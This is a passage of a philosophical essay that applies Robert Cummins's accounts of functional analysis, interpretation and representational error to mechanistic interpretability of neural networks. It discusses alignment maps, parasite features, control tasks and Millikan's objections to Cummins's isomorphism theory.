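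Interpretability can be called "mechanistic" and still be functional analysis. Cummins wanted both an analysis and an account of how the system realises it, and a good account of a circuit provides both. The label matters only when researchers have just the analysis or just the account of how the system works.

### Features before capacities

Olah's team sorted the neurons in InceptionV1's early layers into families before asking how the network detects curves. They grouped the neurons by what makes them respond, such as lines, curves or colour contrasts, which they found by generating an image that activates each neuron as strongly as possible. Much of the later work on language models also starts with features. Researchers commonly use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express the first network's activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active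 at a time. They then name each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

A list of named features contains no analysis of what a larger system can do, so on Cummins's account it doesn't assign functions to the features. It resembles an anatomical atlas, which describes organs but doesn't explain how an animal digests its food. But finding the parts first doesn't make the finished explanation any worse. Anatomists found the heart long before anyone understood circulation. Similarly, researchers found the curve detectors while searching for features and analyzed them afterwards.

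That analysis explains a capacity of some neurons, not of the whole network. Cummins's account permits this because it applies to any system with a capacity. But before analysing a capacity, we need to know that the system has it. The neurons might have responded only to particular curved objects that were common in the training images, so Olah's team tested them on artificial curves and found that they responded whatever the curve's colour or filling. A functional analysis of image classification would also have to establish how much these neurons contribute to recognising, say, a dog.

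Cummins's account also makes it look less worrying that sparse autoencoders yield different sets of features depending on how researchers set them up. Williams and colleagues think that different sets may suit different purposes. Cummins could agree, because we can divide a factory's work by department or by worker and explain its output either way. But a set of features is justified only if it is part of an analysis that passes the tests, and many named features are not yet part of one.

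### Abilities that are hard to specify

In *Interpretational Semantics*, Cummins worried that for much of what people can do, nobody can specify the function they are computing. Language models make this problem easier in one way and worse in another. We have all of a trained network's weights and can compute its output for any input, so we know exactly what function it satisfies. In the Tower Bridge picture, the lower span is complete, but the upper span is often missing. When Cummins's archaeologist dug up an adding machine, there were documents explaining that it added, but we have no such document for what a model is computing when it gives someone good advice.

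Training a model to predict the next token does not supply a useful specification of its abilities. Specifying its ability to give good advice as "predicting what comes next" is no more helpful than specifying face recognition by a list of photographs and names. Causal abstraction doesn't supply one either, because someone has to propose the algorithm before anyone can test whether the network matches it.

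Geiger and colleagues discuss a version of this problem. They find it hard to see what we could demand beyond causal abstraction when explaining one precisely described relation between inputs and outputs. But a task such as summarising a text is open-ended, and no benchmark captures all of it. They suggest that a good explanation of such a task should help us predict what the system will do in new cases. Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces, and can tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down. If the child really compares the two pairs and then compares the results, the child should also succeed with shapes and arrows. If the child fails, we would conclude that the original test missed the ability we were interested in. Work they cite on language models gives this approach some support. Researchers who had located the relevant variables in a model could predict how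 it would do on variants of a task, such as deciding whether a price in Turkish lira lies between two numbers.

This is a good test of whether an analysis is general, but it doesn't remove the need for a specification. We can tell that the child fails with the arrows only because we know the right answer. Kästner and Crook consider a related worry, that we may lack the concepts to describe what a network does, and reply that scientists often invent new ones. New concepts would help us describe the parts, but they wouldn't settle what counts as good advice.

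Rumana's argument suggests that if a network has no standard of correctness apart from what it does, a functional analysis has no task to match its steps to. Researchers can still find out which components produce the behaviour and how to change it. That would explain the behaviour mechanistically, but it wouldn't explain how the model succeeds at something.

### Units and patterns

Cummins noted that in some neural networks the computation operates on individual units, while the meaning belongs to patterns across many units. In such networks, the steps an interpretation describes might not be steps in the network's computation.

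The task with the two pairs shows that the worry is real. Some of the same researchers trained a network to do it, and at first couldn't match the network to the obvious algorithm. No group of neurons corresponded to "the shapes match". They succeeded after rotating the axes along which they measured a layer's activity, so that each variable corresponded to a pattern across neurons.

For example, suppose two neurons have activations $x=1$ and $y=3$, and the meaningful quantities are their sum $s=x+y=4$ and difference $d=y-x=2$. Apart from scale, $s$ and $d$ are the coordinates we get by rotating the axes 45 degrees. To change $s$ to 6 without changing $d$, we must set the neurons to 2 and 4. So an interchange intervention on one meaningful quantity changes both neurons.

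Does the network operate on $x$ and $y$, or on $s$ and $d$? When the next layer takes a weighted sum, there is no difference, because

$$w_1x + w_2y = \frac{w_1+w_2}{2}\,s + \frac{w_2-w_1}{2}\,d.$$

A weighted sum of the neurons is also a weighted sum of the patterns, and both descriptions of the causes are equally true. Since networks consist largely of weighted sums, much of what they do operates on patterns as much as on neurons. But neurons also set negative values to zero, and they do this to $x$ and $y$ separately, not to $s$ and $d$. In that step the neurons have a special status, and Cummins's contrast applies.

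The network that adds modulo 113 contains both kinds of step. Its first and last steps are weighted sums. In between, hundreds of neurons cut off negative values, and only their combined activity yields the sine and cosine of $w_k(a+b)$. We can't describe any single neuron as adding two angles. We can still explain mathematically why the combined activity has this result, but not by dividing the task further. Cummins expected every analysis to end in capacities that need a different sort of explanation. In a network with distributed representation, the analysis may end sooner than in an ordinary program.

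Rotations are also a fairly mild departure from looking at single neurons. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks (which process a sequence one item at a time) that store symbols in a way no rotation would separate. As of 2025, they knew of no case where researchers had found an algorithm's variable encoded this way in a pretrained large language model. If such cases turn out to be common, it will be harder to argue that the patterns we interpret are the ones the network uses.

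### Which work fits

Functional analysis best fits work that begins with a task we can specify without looking inside the network, proposes simpler steps, and tests those steps by intervention. The studies of modular addition, line-breaking, and the two pairs all do this. They are functional analyses, and they are also mechanistic explanations because they identify the parts responsible. The curve circuit fits too, as an analysis of something a group of neurons can do.

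Tracing a model's response to a single prompt is a borderline case of functional analysis. Lindsey and colleagues' two-path account of how a model adds 36 and 59 has the right form. But a capacity is something a system can do across a range of conditions, so the account analyzes a capacity only if the same steps occur in other sums. They also found that one of the features helps to predict the year of a journal volume, which is evidence that the step it carries out is general.

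Probes and lists of features aren't functional analyses by themselves, because they identify parts without explaining how those parts together produce a capacity. Research that only finds a component that changes a model's tone or opinions isn't functional analysis either. It identifies a cause, which may be enough for someone who wants to control the model. Nobody has yet given anything close to a complete functional analysis of the open-ended abilities that make language models useful, and in many cases it isn't clear what capacity the analysis would explain.

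## Which interpretations count

Researchers who test a network by interchange interventions have to decide which alignment maps to allow, and Cummins faced a similar decision with adding machines. If any mapping from a machine's states to numbers counted as an interpretation, every adding machine would already multiply. But engineers had to work hard to build calculators that could multiply as well as add, so some mappings must not count. In *Interpretational Semantics*, Cummins tried to say which mappings do count, and only partly succeeded.

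### An adding machine that multiplies

Suppose we read the buttons of an adding machine in the usual way but take the display to stand for the product of the two numbers entered. The display then stands for the right product every time. Cummins calls this cheating because we have to do the multiplication ourselves to know what the display means, and because we never have to look at the display.

If we look at the display, the reading fails. After we enter 2 and 2, the display shows "4", which has to mean 4. After we enter 1 and 3, it shows "4" again, but now "4" has to mean 3. We can avoid the contradiction only by letting the meaning of "4" depend on which buttons we pressed.

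The reading still gives a one-to-one mapping between addition and multiplication, since it pairs each sum with the product of the same two numbers. An interpretation must therefore be more than a one-to-one mapping. Cummins next considers requiring an isomorphism, which must also preserve structure. This rules out the multiplier, because any number times zero is zero, and no number plays that role in addition. But isomorphism still allows too much. For example, we can interpret the machine as computing $2\pi(x+y)$. If we enter 2 and 3, we read the display "5" as $10\pi$, the circumference of a circle with radius 5. This mapping preserves structure, but according to Cummins the machine computes only $x+y$, and we multiply by $2\pi$ when we interpret the display.

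That verdict is hard to reconcile with his view of labels. Suppose we paint "31.4" over the "5" on the display and relabel the remaining numbers the same way, multiplying each by $2\pi$. The painted machine seems to compute $2\pi(x+y)$ without our help. But Cummins holds that labels make no difference to what a machine's states represent, so the unpainted machine should compute it too.

Isomorphism also still allows some interpretations as multiplication if we leave out zero. We can let each number $n$ on the buttons and display stand for $2^n$.

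| Numbers entered | Display | Product of the numbers entered | Reading each $n$ as $2^n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 | $4 \times 4 = 16$ |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 3 | $2 \times 8 = 16$ |
| 0 and 4 | 4 | 0 | $1 \times 16 = 16$ |

Now "4" always means 16, and the machine correctly multiplies powers of 2. We need a table of powers to use it this way, but we never have to multiply the two numbers ourselves. People used to multiply with tables of logarithms for the same reason, and the transformer that multiplies modulo 113 apparently adds logarithms too. So an adding machine can multiply in a respectable sense, and we need a way to tell this interpretation from the one that leaves the multiplication to us.

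### Direct interpretation

Cummins says only a *direct* interpretation counts, meaning that "the system has to do the work, not the interpretation function". He admits he can't define directness. It seems necessary to him that the interpretation not have the function built into it and that it not ignore the machine's inputs and outputs. But he thinks both conditions are shaky, and he shows how to get around them.

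A lookup table gets around the first. An adding machine accepts only finitely many pairs of numbers, so someone could list the product of every pair, and a person who used the list would not be multiplying. Whoever made the table had to multiply, but Cummins can't see how to use that fact in a definition. Counting lookup as a kind of computing doesn't help, because legitimate interpretations can require computing too. An adding machine that works in base 3 displays 32 as "1012", and some people would find translating this as hard as adding. And with enough practice, someone might read products off an adding machine as easily as we read a familiar notation. Cummins concludes that directness should depend on the complexity "(or something)" of the mapping, not on what an interpreter has to do.

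The second condition is even easier to get around. We can keep the cheating interpretation but add that "5" means there is no answer. We then have to look at the display every time, if only to check that it isn't "5".

Cummins's next example is a function just like addition, except that its value is Richard Nixon whenever the sum would be 5. Nixon counts as 5 in further sums, so Nixon plus 1 is 6. An adding machine instantiates this function if a displayed "5" stands for Nixon, so calculators would sometimes represent Nixon. This mapping is very simple and doesn't ignore the display, so Cummins objects to the function instead. The machine's "5" tracks what happens to Nixon only according to a function that someone made up for the purpose. But Cummins has no general account of which functions are made up in this way. He therefore needs one restriction on mappings and another on functions,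 but he can't define either one.

Cummins nevertheless argues that the problem must have a solution. He reasons that the usual explanation of how adding machines add is correct and relies on a notion of interpretation that excludes some mappings, so such a notion must exist, even if nobody has defined it. He assumes this from then on and leaves the job of "filling this hole or widening it enough to sink the ship" to someone else.

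This is a good argument that the usual reading of an adding machine differs in some real way from the cheating one. We can support its first premise without any theory of interpretation, because someone who can't multiply can still use the machine to find sums but can't use it to find products by the cheating method. However, the argument doesn't show that a single notion covers every case, or that we could define that notion without mentioning what people find easy or useful. Cummins says that directness looks "rather subjective and relativistic".

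The argument also works only where we already know that the explanation is correct, as we do with adding machines. But when a researcher explains a network's behaviour by saying that one of its states represents whether two shapes match, we are still trying to find out whether the explanation is correct, so we can't rely on it to show that the mapping behind it is legitimate.

### Rocks and walls

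Philosophers usually discuss this problem in a more general form. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton (a simple abstract machine that moves from one state to another). John Searle argued similarly in 1992 that the molecules in a wall move in some pattern that matches the steps of a word-processing program.

The wheel in the three-state device moves from $a$ to $b$ and back to $a$ when someone presses $b$ and then $c$. A rock warming in the sun also passes through three states at three successive moments. If we let its first and third states stand for $a$ and its second for $b$, the rock goes through the same sequence as the wheel.

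David Chalmers replied that an implementation must match what the computation would have done in other circumstances, as well as what it did. If someone had pressed $c$ first, the wheel would have moved to $c$, but nothing in the rock corresponds to this. He also requires the right internal structure. Geiger and colleagues point out that Putnam and Searle treated each state of a computation as an undivided whole. Chalmers instead divides it into components, like the digits of a number, and requires distinct parts of the physical system to correspond to them and to affect one another as the components do.

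*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives another reply, based on description length. Relabelling a wall's states afterwards can't make the wall give independent outputs to different inputs. The wall's state at one moment largely determines its state at the next, so a description of the first needs little added to cover the second.

These replies deal with the rock and the wall, but not with the adding machine. The cheating interpretation gets every counterfactual right. If we had entered 5 and 6, the display would have stood for 30. The machine also responds differently to different inputs. Chalmers's requirement of internal structure looks more promising, because a multiplier goes through steps that an adder doesn't, but we can probably find those steps in the adder too if we may interpret its internal states as freely as its display.

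### Any network and any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a result of this kind for neural networks. Suppose that a network and an algorithm meet five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all pieces of text can.
2. No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
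4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network already does the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues allow any one-to-one redescription of each layer's states, however complicated. There is then an alignment map under which the network passes every interchange intervention.

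The proof shows how such a map can mislead us about a network that has simply memorised the answers to the task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. By the second condition, each state of a layer identifies the input that produced it. The map redescribes these states in new coordinates, chosen so that each coordinate alone identifies the input. We then label one coordinate "shapes match", and it does carry that information, but it also carries everything else about the input.

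Now we replace this coordinate with its value from a second input. The result is usually a combination of coordinates that never occurs when the network runs normally, so the map may turn it back into any network state not already in use. The combination identifies both inputs, so it determines the algorithm's answer. By the third condition, some network states produce that answer, and the map turns the combination into one of them. The network passes the test although no part of it compares shapes.

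As with the cheating multiplier, the mapping has the function built into it. Chalmers's requirements don't exclude it, because it gets every counterfactual right and gives each variable its own coordinate, but these coordinates are parts of the network only under the redescription. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that we can't infer from agreement under interventions where in the network each variable is represented.

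A counterfactual test is supposed to show what the network would do if the shapes didn't match. But the map determines which physical change counts as making "shapes match" false. If the map is unrestricted, we can define it so that a different change counts for each pair of inputs, and always one that produces the answer we want.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps to see whether they could find one. They used sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the right next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names, and uses it to pick the name of the person who receives the mango. Untrained language models with random weights can't do this task, but under a complex enough map, they matched the algorithm in 100 per cent of interventions.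 This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. These networks couldn't, so the map must have supplied the ability.

They also followed a model with 410 million parameters through its training. It began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps, but the most complex map gave nearly perfect results at every stage. In a small network trained on the task with two pairs, the comparisons had seemed easy to find in the early layers and hard to find in the third when the maps were linear. With a complex map, this difference disappeared. But an algorithm that first copies one of the four objects scored about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small for it.

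Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger version of the arguments about rocks and walls, but suggest that it could also be good news. The proof gives us a way to control a network in terms we understand, such as "shapes match", and on many accounts of explanation, knowing how to control something is a large part of explaining it. But this control is weak, because we first have to work out the answer ourselves and then find a state that produces it. We could control almost any system this way if we could put it into any state we liked, and we would learn very little about how it normally works.

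### Linear maps

Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, whose new coordinates are weighted sums of the old ones. One reason is that the next layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums, so it could easily use whatever a linear map extracts. This suggests defining an interpretation of a network as direct if the next part of the network could carry it out in one step.

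The results with linear maps are more believable. In the experiment with names, the linear map did well only once the model could do the task. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think the network encodes the variable linearly, but that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. Cummins was in much the same position with directness. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so it too may have supplied some of the ability.

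Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linear maps can also make a model appear to follow a rule that it doesn't. Their first example is a rule that no competent model of English follows: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman are".

A toy case shows how a linear map can make a model seem to follow this rule. Suppose that one neuron, $g$, is $-1$ for "man" and $1$ for "woman", and that nothing later in the network uses it. Another neuron, $v$, makes the verb singular when it is negative and plural when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so $v=-1$ for both. Now describe the layer by $g$ and

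$$q = v - 2g.$$

For "man", $q = -1 + 2 = 1$. If we replace $g$ by its value for "woman" and hold $q$ fixed, we get

$$v = q + 2g = 1 + 2 = 3,$$

and the verb becomes plural. It looks as if the gender of the subject controls the verb. But if we had held $v$ fixed instead of $q$, the verb would not have changed. The connection between the two neurons is entirely in the map.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines a direction that distinguishes inputs with an unrelated direction that affects the output. They proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two directions separate the network's states clearly enough, and they found one for the nonsensical grammar rule in a real language model.

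Unlike that rule, the second example from Sutter and colleagues is plausible. It is an account of addition in which Llama-3.1-8B records whether to carry a one from the units to the tens. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so replacing the first sum's carry state with the second's should make the model answer 81. Earlier researchers could not find this variable using a map that could only rotate the axes. Sutter and colleagues allowed a rotation followed by any invertible linear map on just two dimensions, and the interventions then worked well.

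They next deleted those two dimensions from the model. Its accuracy on two-digit sums fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1. Other components may have made up for the loss, but the model can evidently add almost as well without these dimensions. A similar map could also use the supposed carry to change the sum by amounts other than ten, which a real carry shouldn't do.

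Linearity therefore excludes many cheating maps, but it doesn't define directness. Neither does the definition of a parasite feature, which requires the two directions to be causally independent in the network. Sutter and colleagues say they use "causally independent" informally because it is hard to define for a deep network. They offer conditions that should usually be enough for independence, such as the two directions concerning unrelated things, like gender and number. We can apply that condition to grammar because we already know how English works.

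### Simplicity, new inputs and computing power

Cummins suggested looking at the complexity of the mapping. A limit on the mapping's length would exclude the huge lookup table and most of the maps the theorem allows. But it wouldn't exclude the original cheating interpretation, because "multiply the two numbers entered" is a short rule.

A better measure might be how much the machine helps. We could compare the shortest instructions for finding a product with the machine and without it. Under the cheating interpretation, the machine doesn't shorten the instructions, because they still have to explain how to multiply. Under the powers-of-2 interpretation it does, because they only have to explain how to read the numbers. The base-3 machine passes too. Translating its display may be hard, but the rules for translating don't mention addition and would work equally well for a base-3 machine that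 subtracts.

This comes close to what Cummins meant by saying that the system has to do the work. But it makes directness a matter of degree and sets no threshold for how much help is enough. It is also hard to apply to a network, because there is no general method for finding shortest descriptions. Sutter and colleagues conclude that once we allow non-linear maps, we have no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

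Testing a map on new inputs is easier. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, it did badly, which suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names. Geiger and colleagues argue that a map is unlikely to work for new inputs if it describes the network in terms that don't match how the network works. But this test detects only maps that memorise. The cheating multiplier works for every pair of numbers, because its interpretation follows a general rule. The supposed carry also worked on sums not used to train the map. So success on new inputs doesn't show whether the network or the map is doing the computation.

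We could instead limit what the map can compute. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that never make a state larger. This would rule out the toy example above, in which a change of 2 in $g$ became a change of 4 in $v$. But rotations also meet this condition, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove, though only under stricter assumptions, that parasite features can exist even under rotations.

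How strong a map can safely be also depends on the function. If two shapes are each coded as 0 or 1, no weighted sum of the codes can separate the pairs that match from the pairs that differ, so a linear map that finds "shapes match" must be relying on something the network has computed. But whether to carry a one depends only on whether the two units digits add up to at least ten. If a network encodes the digits in a simple way, a linear map can work this out by itself.

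Requiring a map to be too weak to compute the function from the inputs alone would be a fairly precise version of Cummins's first condition, but it would exclude too much. If translating from base 3 is as hard as adding, a map that can translate the display can probably add as well. The base-3 machine would then not count as an adding machine, and Cummins rightly wanted it to.

### Checking who does the work

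Even without a definition of directness, researchers can test whether a good fit comes from the map itself rather than from the network. Probes raise a simpler version of this problem. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks, in which a probe has to learn labels assigned to words at random. The network had no chance to learn these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. If the probe does about equally well on a real property, such as whether a word is a noun, its success is poor evidence that the network represents that property.

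We can test an alignment map similarly by keeping the same kind of map and replacing the network with one that can't do the task. The complex maps that Sutter, Minder and colleagues used fail this test, because they worked perfectly on models with random weights. The cheating multiplier also fails, because we could replace the adding machine with a brick and still get every product right. The powers-of-2 reading passes, because it gives wrong answers once the machine stops adding.

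A parasite feature might pass this test because it uses a direction that controls the trained network's output, and a random network may have no such direction. In that case, deleting the state, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues did with the supposed carry, is a better check.

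## Content and target: how a representation can be wrong

An interpretation of a network must allow for the network being wrong. If researchers reinterpret a state every time it leads to an error, they will never find a mistake. Theories on which a state represents whatever causes it face the same difficulty, known as the disjunction problem. If someone sees a horse on a dark night and it causes the state that cows normally cause, then on these theories the state represents "cow or horse", and the person has made no mistake.

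Jerry Fodor replied that horses can cause the state only because cows do. If cows didn't cause it, horses that look like cows wouldn't either, but cows would still cause it if horses didn't. Johnson (2002), in *Structural Semantics*, objects that the two animals share a look, and that this look causes the state both times. A causal theory then seems to imply that the state represents the look, and so was right both times. Cummins calls repairs like Fodor's "rather precious". In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), he instead starts with an account of error and asks what content must be like if that account is correct.

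### The chess machine

Suppose a chess machine stores positions in a grid. Each entry stands for a square and either names the piece on it or is 0. The machine is playing White in an endgame, with a king, bishop and knight against a lone king. It predicts that the black king will move into the corner, considers a reply with its own king, and predicts that the black king will then step out again. Call the resulting position $P_2$. To judge its reply, the machine needs a grid that represents $P_2$, but it builds one that represents a different position, $P_3$. In $P_3$ the player to move isn't in check but has no legal move, so the game is drawn by stalemate. The machine rejects the reply to avoid a draw that wouldn't have happened.

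The grid's *content* is $P_3$, because that is the position it fits. Its *target* is $P_2$, because the machine is using it to represent $P_2$ on this occasion. In general, using a representation $r$ for a target $t$ is an error exactly when $t$ does not satisfy the content of $r$.

Cummins argues that content and target must be fixed independently. If the grid's content determined its target, the target would be $P_3$. If the target determined the content, the grid would represent $P_2$ merely because the machine's task required it. Either way, there would be no error. Likewise, when the person applies a representation of a cow to a horse, one thing must make it a representation of a cow and something else must make the horse its target.

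On this account, there is nothing wrong with the grid. It would have been correct if the machine had used it for a position in which the pieces stood that way. Johnson concludes that Cummins has explained how we misapply representations, not how a representation can be inaccurate. Someone misapplies a good map of Michigan's Upper Peninsula, for example, if they use it to find their way around Florida. Johnson's conclusion seems right, but it is a weak objection, because a representation can mislead a system only when the system uses it for something.

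Error is also different from falsehood. Suppose a student learns that people recognise letters more easily in words than alone, and that the same is true of letters in anything pronounceable, whether or not it is a word. The student remembers only the narrower fact and chooses it in an exam where the broader one is the best answer. This choice is an error even though the answer is true. Conversely, a mathematician refuting a claim by deriving a contradiction from it has to represent the false claim, and makes no error by doing so.

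Cummins also holds that beliefs get their content from "applications", his term for uses of a representation for a target. The grid for $P_3$ represents only an arrangement of pieces. If the machine uses it for the position after the three moves, the machine believes that the position after those moves is $P_3$, and if it uses the same grid for the current position, it believes that the current position is $P_3$. Two beliefs can also have the same content but different targets. We believe that the cat is in the basket if we want to know what is in the basket and represent the cat, or if we want to know where the cat is and represent the basket. If the cat is really in the garden, we are wrong about the contents of the basket in the first case and about the location of the cat in the second.

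### What fixes a target

A chess program might have a variable called CURRENT_POSITION. The rest of the program treats whatever grid is stored there as the current position, so the program can go wrong if that grid fits some other position. The current position is the target because the rest of the program uses the variable this way, not because of the variable's name. Programmers choose the name because they have designed the program to use the variable this way.

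Cummins calls a mechanism whose function is to represent a certain thing an *intender*. The part of the program that stores grids in CURRENT_POSITION is an intender, and a simple visual system may be one for the layout of nearby objects. The intender and the world both help fix the target. The program's design makes the current position the target, and the game determines what that position is. Intenders can also use each other's results. The intender for "the position after these moves" needs another to supply the moves, so a system can have an unlimited number of targets without a separate mechanism for each.

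The same representation can be correct in one intender and an error in another. After Pavlov's training, a dog that hears a bell forms a representation of food. The representation is correct if the intender's function is to represent what the dog should expect next, but it would be an error if its function were to represent the sound the dog is hearing.

For Cummins, a representation's target is what it is supposed to represent, given the system's design. He rejects the view that the target is whatever the system must represent in order to succeed, because success depends on many other things, and a system can succeed by luck. For example, a chess machine may avoid a bad move because it has misrepresented the move's consequences.

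According to Johnson, Cummins holds that an intender has the function of representing $t$ if the fit between $t$ and the representations it produces explains what the intender contributes to the larger system. Suppose someone drives around East Lansing with a map that perfectly fits an imaginary town, East Splansing, whose streets are slightly different. To explain which of the driver's turns are wrong, we have to compare the map with East Lansing, so East Lansing is the target. This is close to the 1975 account of function, because the fit matters for its role in explaining what the whole system can do.

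Johnson sees a difficulty with the word "function" here, and describes a program that was supposed to average five grades. The grades added up to 379, so their average was 75.8, but a mistake in the loop made the program divide by 6 and give 63.2. If the function of the variable Average is what the program computes for it, then its target is the total divided by 6, and the variable is correct. The result is an error only if "function" means purpose, and here the purpose came from the programmer. Cummins's answer helps if a larger system uses the result. For instance, if a school ranks students by it, the true average explains which students end up in the wrong place.

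### Forced and unforced errors

In *More about Error*, the third chapter of the book, Cummins distinguishes forced from unforced errors. Let $R$ be the scheme a system uses to represent a domain, and suppose the system applies $r$, a member of $R$, to a target $t$ that $r$ does not represent. The error is *forced* if no member of $R$ represents $t$, and *unforced* if some other member does.

The Fahrenheit scale, for example, can't represent ratios of temperature. 80 is twice 40, but something at 80 °F is only about 8 per cent hotter, measured from absolute zero, than something at 40 °F. A chess program that records only which piece is on each square can't represent whether a player may still castle, since that depends on whether the king or the rook has already moved. If its target includes the right to castle, it will make forced errors. But when a zoologist who knows all about voles mistakes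 one for a mouse, the error is unforced, because the zoologist could have represented it correctly.

A system may also have an adequate scheme that it can't fully use. In Galileo's geometry of motion, the right figure for a body whose acceleration varies is a triangle with one curved side. The figure represents the distance correctly, but geometers of the time had no way to compare its area with those of other figures. A system needs a new scheme to avoid forced errors, but it can avoid unforced ones by choosing better from the scheme it has.

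An inaccurate representation can still be useful. Cummins gives the example of a field mouse that often takes crows for hawks. Crows are much more common than hawks, so the mouse makes many mistakes, but a slower and more accurate way of telling them apart might get it killed. Very small errors can also be fatal, such as mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one. If "accurate" just meant "useful", we couldn't describe the mouse's situation, in which the less accurate method is more useful.

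### Why content cannot depend on use

The mouse illustrates Cummins's main argument in 1996, that no theory can explain content by use and still allow for error. Suppose the content of the chess machine's grid depends on how the machine uses it. We can then imagine a game, "schess", that is like chess except that the machine's bad move counts as a good one. Everything the machine does is at least as consistent with playing schess well as with playing chess badly. On such a theory, any evidence that the machine has made a mistake is better evidence that we have misinterpreted it.

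It doesn't help to reply that content depends on how a system uses its states when all goes well, because we can't know whether all has gone well without knowing whether the machine is playing chess or schess. Setting aside uses that result from breakdowns or a lack of memory would still leave in too many errors, since a system in perfect condition can reason correctly from misleading evidence and reach a wrong result.

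Another reply is that correct uses are those that helped the system's ancestors to survive. Cummins objects that a trout may do well by snapping at every small dark particle if enough of them are insects and few are harmful, so its useful applications of a representation include many wrong ones. Also, if flies and particles usually occur together in a frog's surroundings, we can't tell from evolution which of them a state in the frog's visual system represents. He also thinks this theory reverses the explanation. A rat's mental map of a maze is useful because it matches the maze. If it counted as matching only because it was useful, the match could not explain the rat's success.

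Cummins's own answer in 1989 was to accept both interpretations and say that the machine makes an error relative to chess but not relative to schess. He writes in a footnote that he took this route, "I blush to admit", and he now thinks it gives up the idea that use determines content. It allows for error only if we have already fixed what the grid means under each interpretation, and the machine's use of the grid didn't fix that.

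The change may not matter much for a calculator. Suppose a device adds 19, 18 and 25. The units come to 22, so it should write 2 and carry 2, but it carries only 1 and gives 52 instead of 62. Cummins admits that calling it an adder that misrepresented a carry is not much better than calling it a device that correctly computes some other function. The notion of error is more useful when we want to separate bad representations from bad reasoning. If we give Sherlock Holmes false information, he will accuse the wrong person even though he reasons perfectly. If we held a theory that makes content depend on use, we would have to count this as poor reasoning, and would then find it hard to explain why Holmes does so well when his information is good.

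### Content as isomorphism

Since content can't come from use, Cummins looks for it in the structure of the representation. According to the definition that Johnson quotes, a structure $R$ represents a structure $C$ when there is a mapping between them such that

1. for every object in $C$ there is exactly one corresponding object in $R$;
2. for every relation in $C$ there is exactly one corresponding relation in $R$; and
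3. whenever a relation in $C$ holds of some objects, the corresponding relation in $R$ holds of the corresponding objects.

In the chess machine, the objects in $C$ are squares and those in $R$ are entries in the grid. Adjacency on the board corresponds to adjacency in the grid, and holding the black king corresponds to containing the letter "k". A single entry represents a square only because the whole grid represents the board. According to Cummins, ordinary sentences convey messages by convention rather than representing in this way.

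Cummins's positive accounts of representation from 1989 and 1996 both rely on isomorphism, and Johnson thinks very little changed between them. But they apply isomorphism to different things. In the 1989 account, it holds between two functions, so what a state represents depends on what the machine does with it. In the 1996 account, it holds between the representation itself and the thing represented. The data structure in the failed bridge program therefore doesn't represent the opponent's hand on the 1989 theory, but on the 1996 theory it can, as long as it has the right structure.

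One difficulty is that a structure is usually isomorphic to many things, and often to the same thing in several ways. Cummins's example is a toy car that steers through a maze using a card with a slit in it. As the car moves, it pulls the card through itself, and a pin in the slit turns the wheels. If the slit has the right shape, the car turns where the maze does. If we put the card in upside down, the slit is still isomorphic to the maze, but each left turn in the slit now corresponds to a right turn in the maze, so the car crashes. Cummins says that if someone holds a map the wrong way round and gets lost, "that is not the map's fault". The map contains the information, but the traveller has failed to use it. Cummins also denies that it matters how many other things a representation fits, because we explain a system's performance by whether the representation fits the target.

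### Millikan's objections

Millikan, in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, argues that this defence assumes too much. An isomorphism holds between sets of objects with given relations, but a grid in a computer or a pattern of activity in a brain doesn't come divided into parts. Someone has to supply a rule that specifies which parts and relations count, and which part corresponds to what. Without such a rule, an object is isomorphic to almost anything.

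The chess machine shows how serious this is. The positions $P_2$ and $P_3$ contain the same four pieces on different squares, so we can pair the entries of the grid with the squares of the board in an unusual order that makes the grid for $P_3$ fit $P_2$ perfectly. Neighbouring entries will no longer always stand for neighbouring squares, but we have not yet established that being neighbours is one of the relations that count. Under this reading the machine has made no error. Cummins can say that a representation can harmlessly fit many things besides its target, but only if it sometimes fails to fit its target, which never happens if every reading is allowed.

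Millikan's other main objection concerns the consumer, her term for the part of the system that uses the representation. In her own theory, the producer of a representation has the job of making something its consumer can use, so the consumer's way of reading it helps to determine its content. Cummins appeals to intended use to fix the target but ignores how the consumer is meant to read the representation. On his account, a system can therefore apply a representation correctly and break down as a result. The upside-down card is such a case, and Millikan finds it peculiar to call it correct.

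She also thinks Cummins looks for structure in the wrong place. A bee's possible dances form a system, though any one dance has little internal structure that matters. Rotating a dance by 20 degrees gives a dance for flowers 20 degrees further round. The isomorphism is between the whole set of dances and the whole set of directions. Cummins seems to need something like this too, since a forced error is one that a *scheme* of representation makes unavoidable, and a scheme includes a rule for reading its members. Her view also fits the line-breaking model better, because the order of the points on its curve matches the order of the counts, while a single point has no structure that resembles a number.

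Cummins responded in the same issue of *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* (*Reply to Millikan*, 2000). The objection about reading rules seems to me decisive against the 1996 theory as the book states it.

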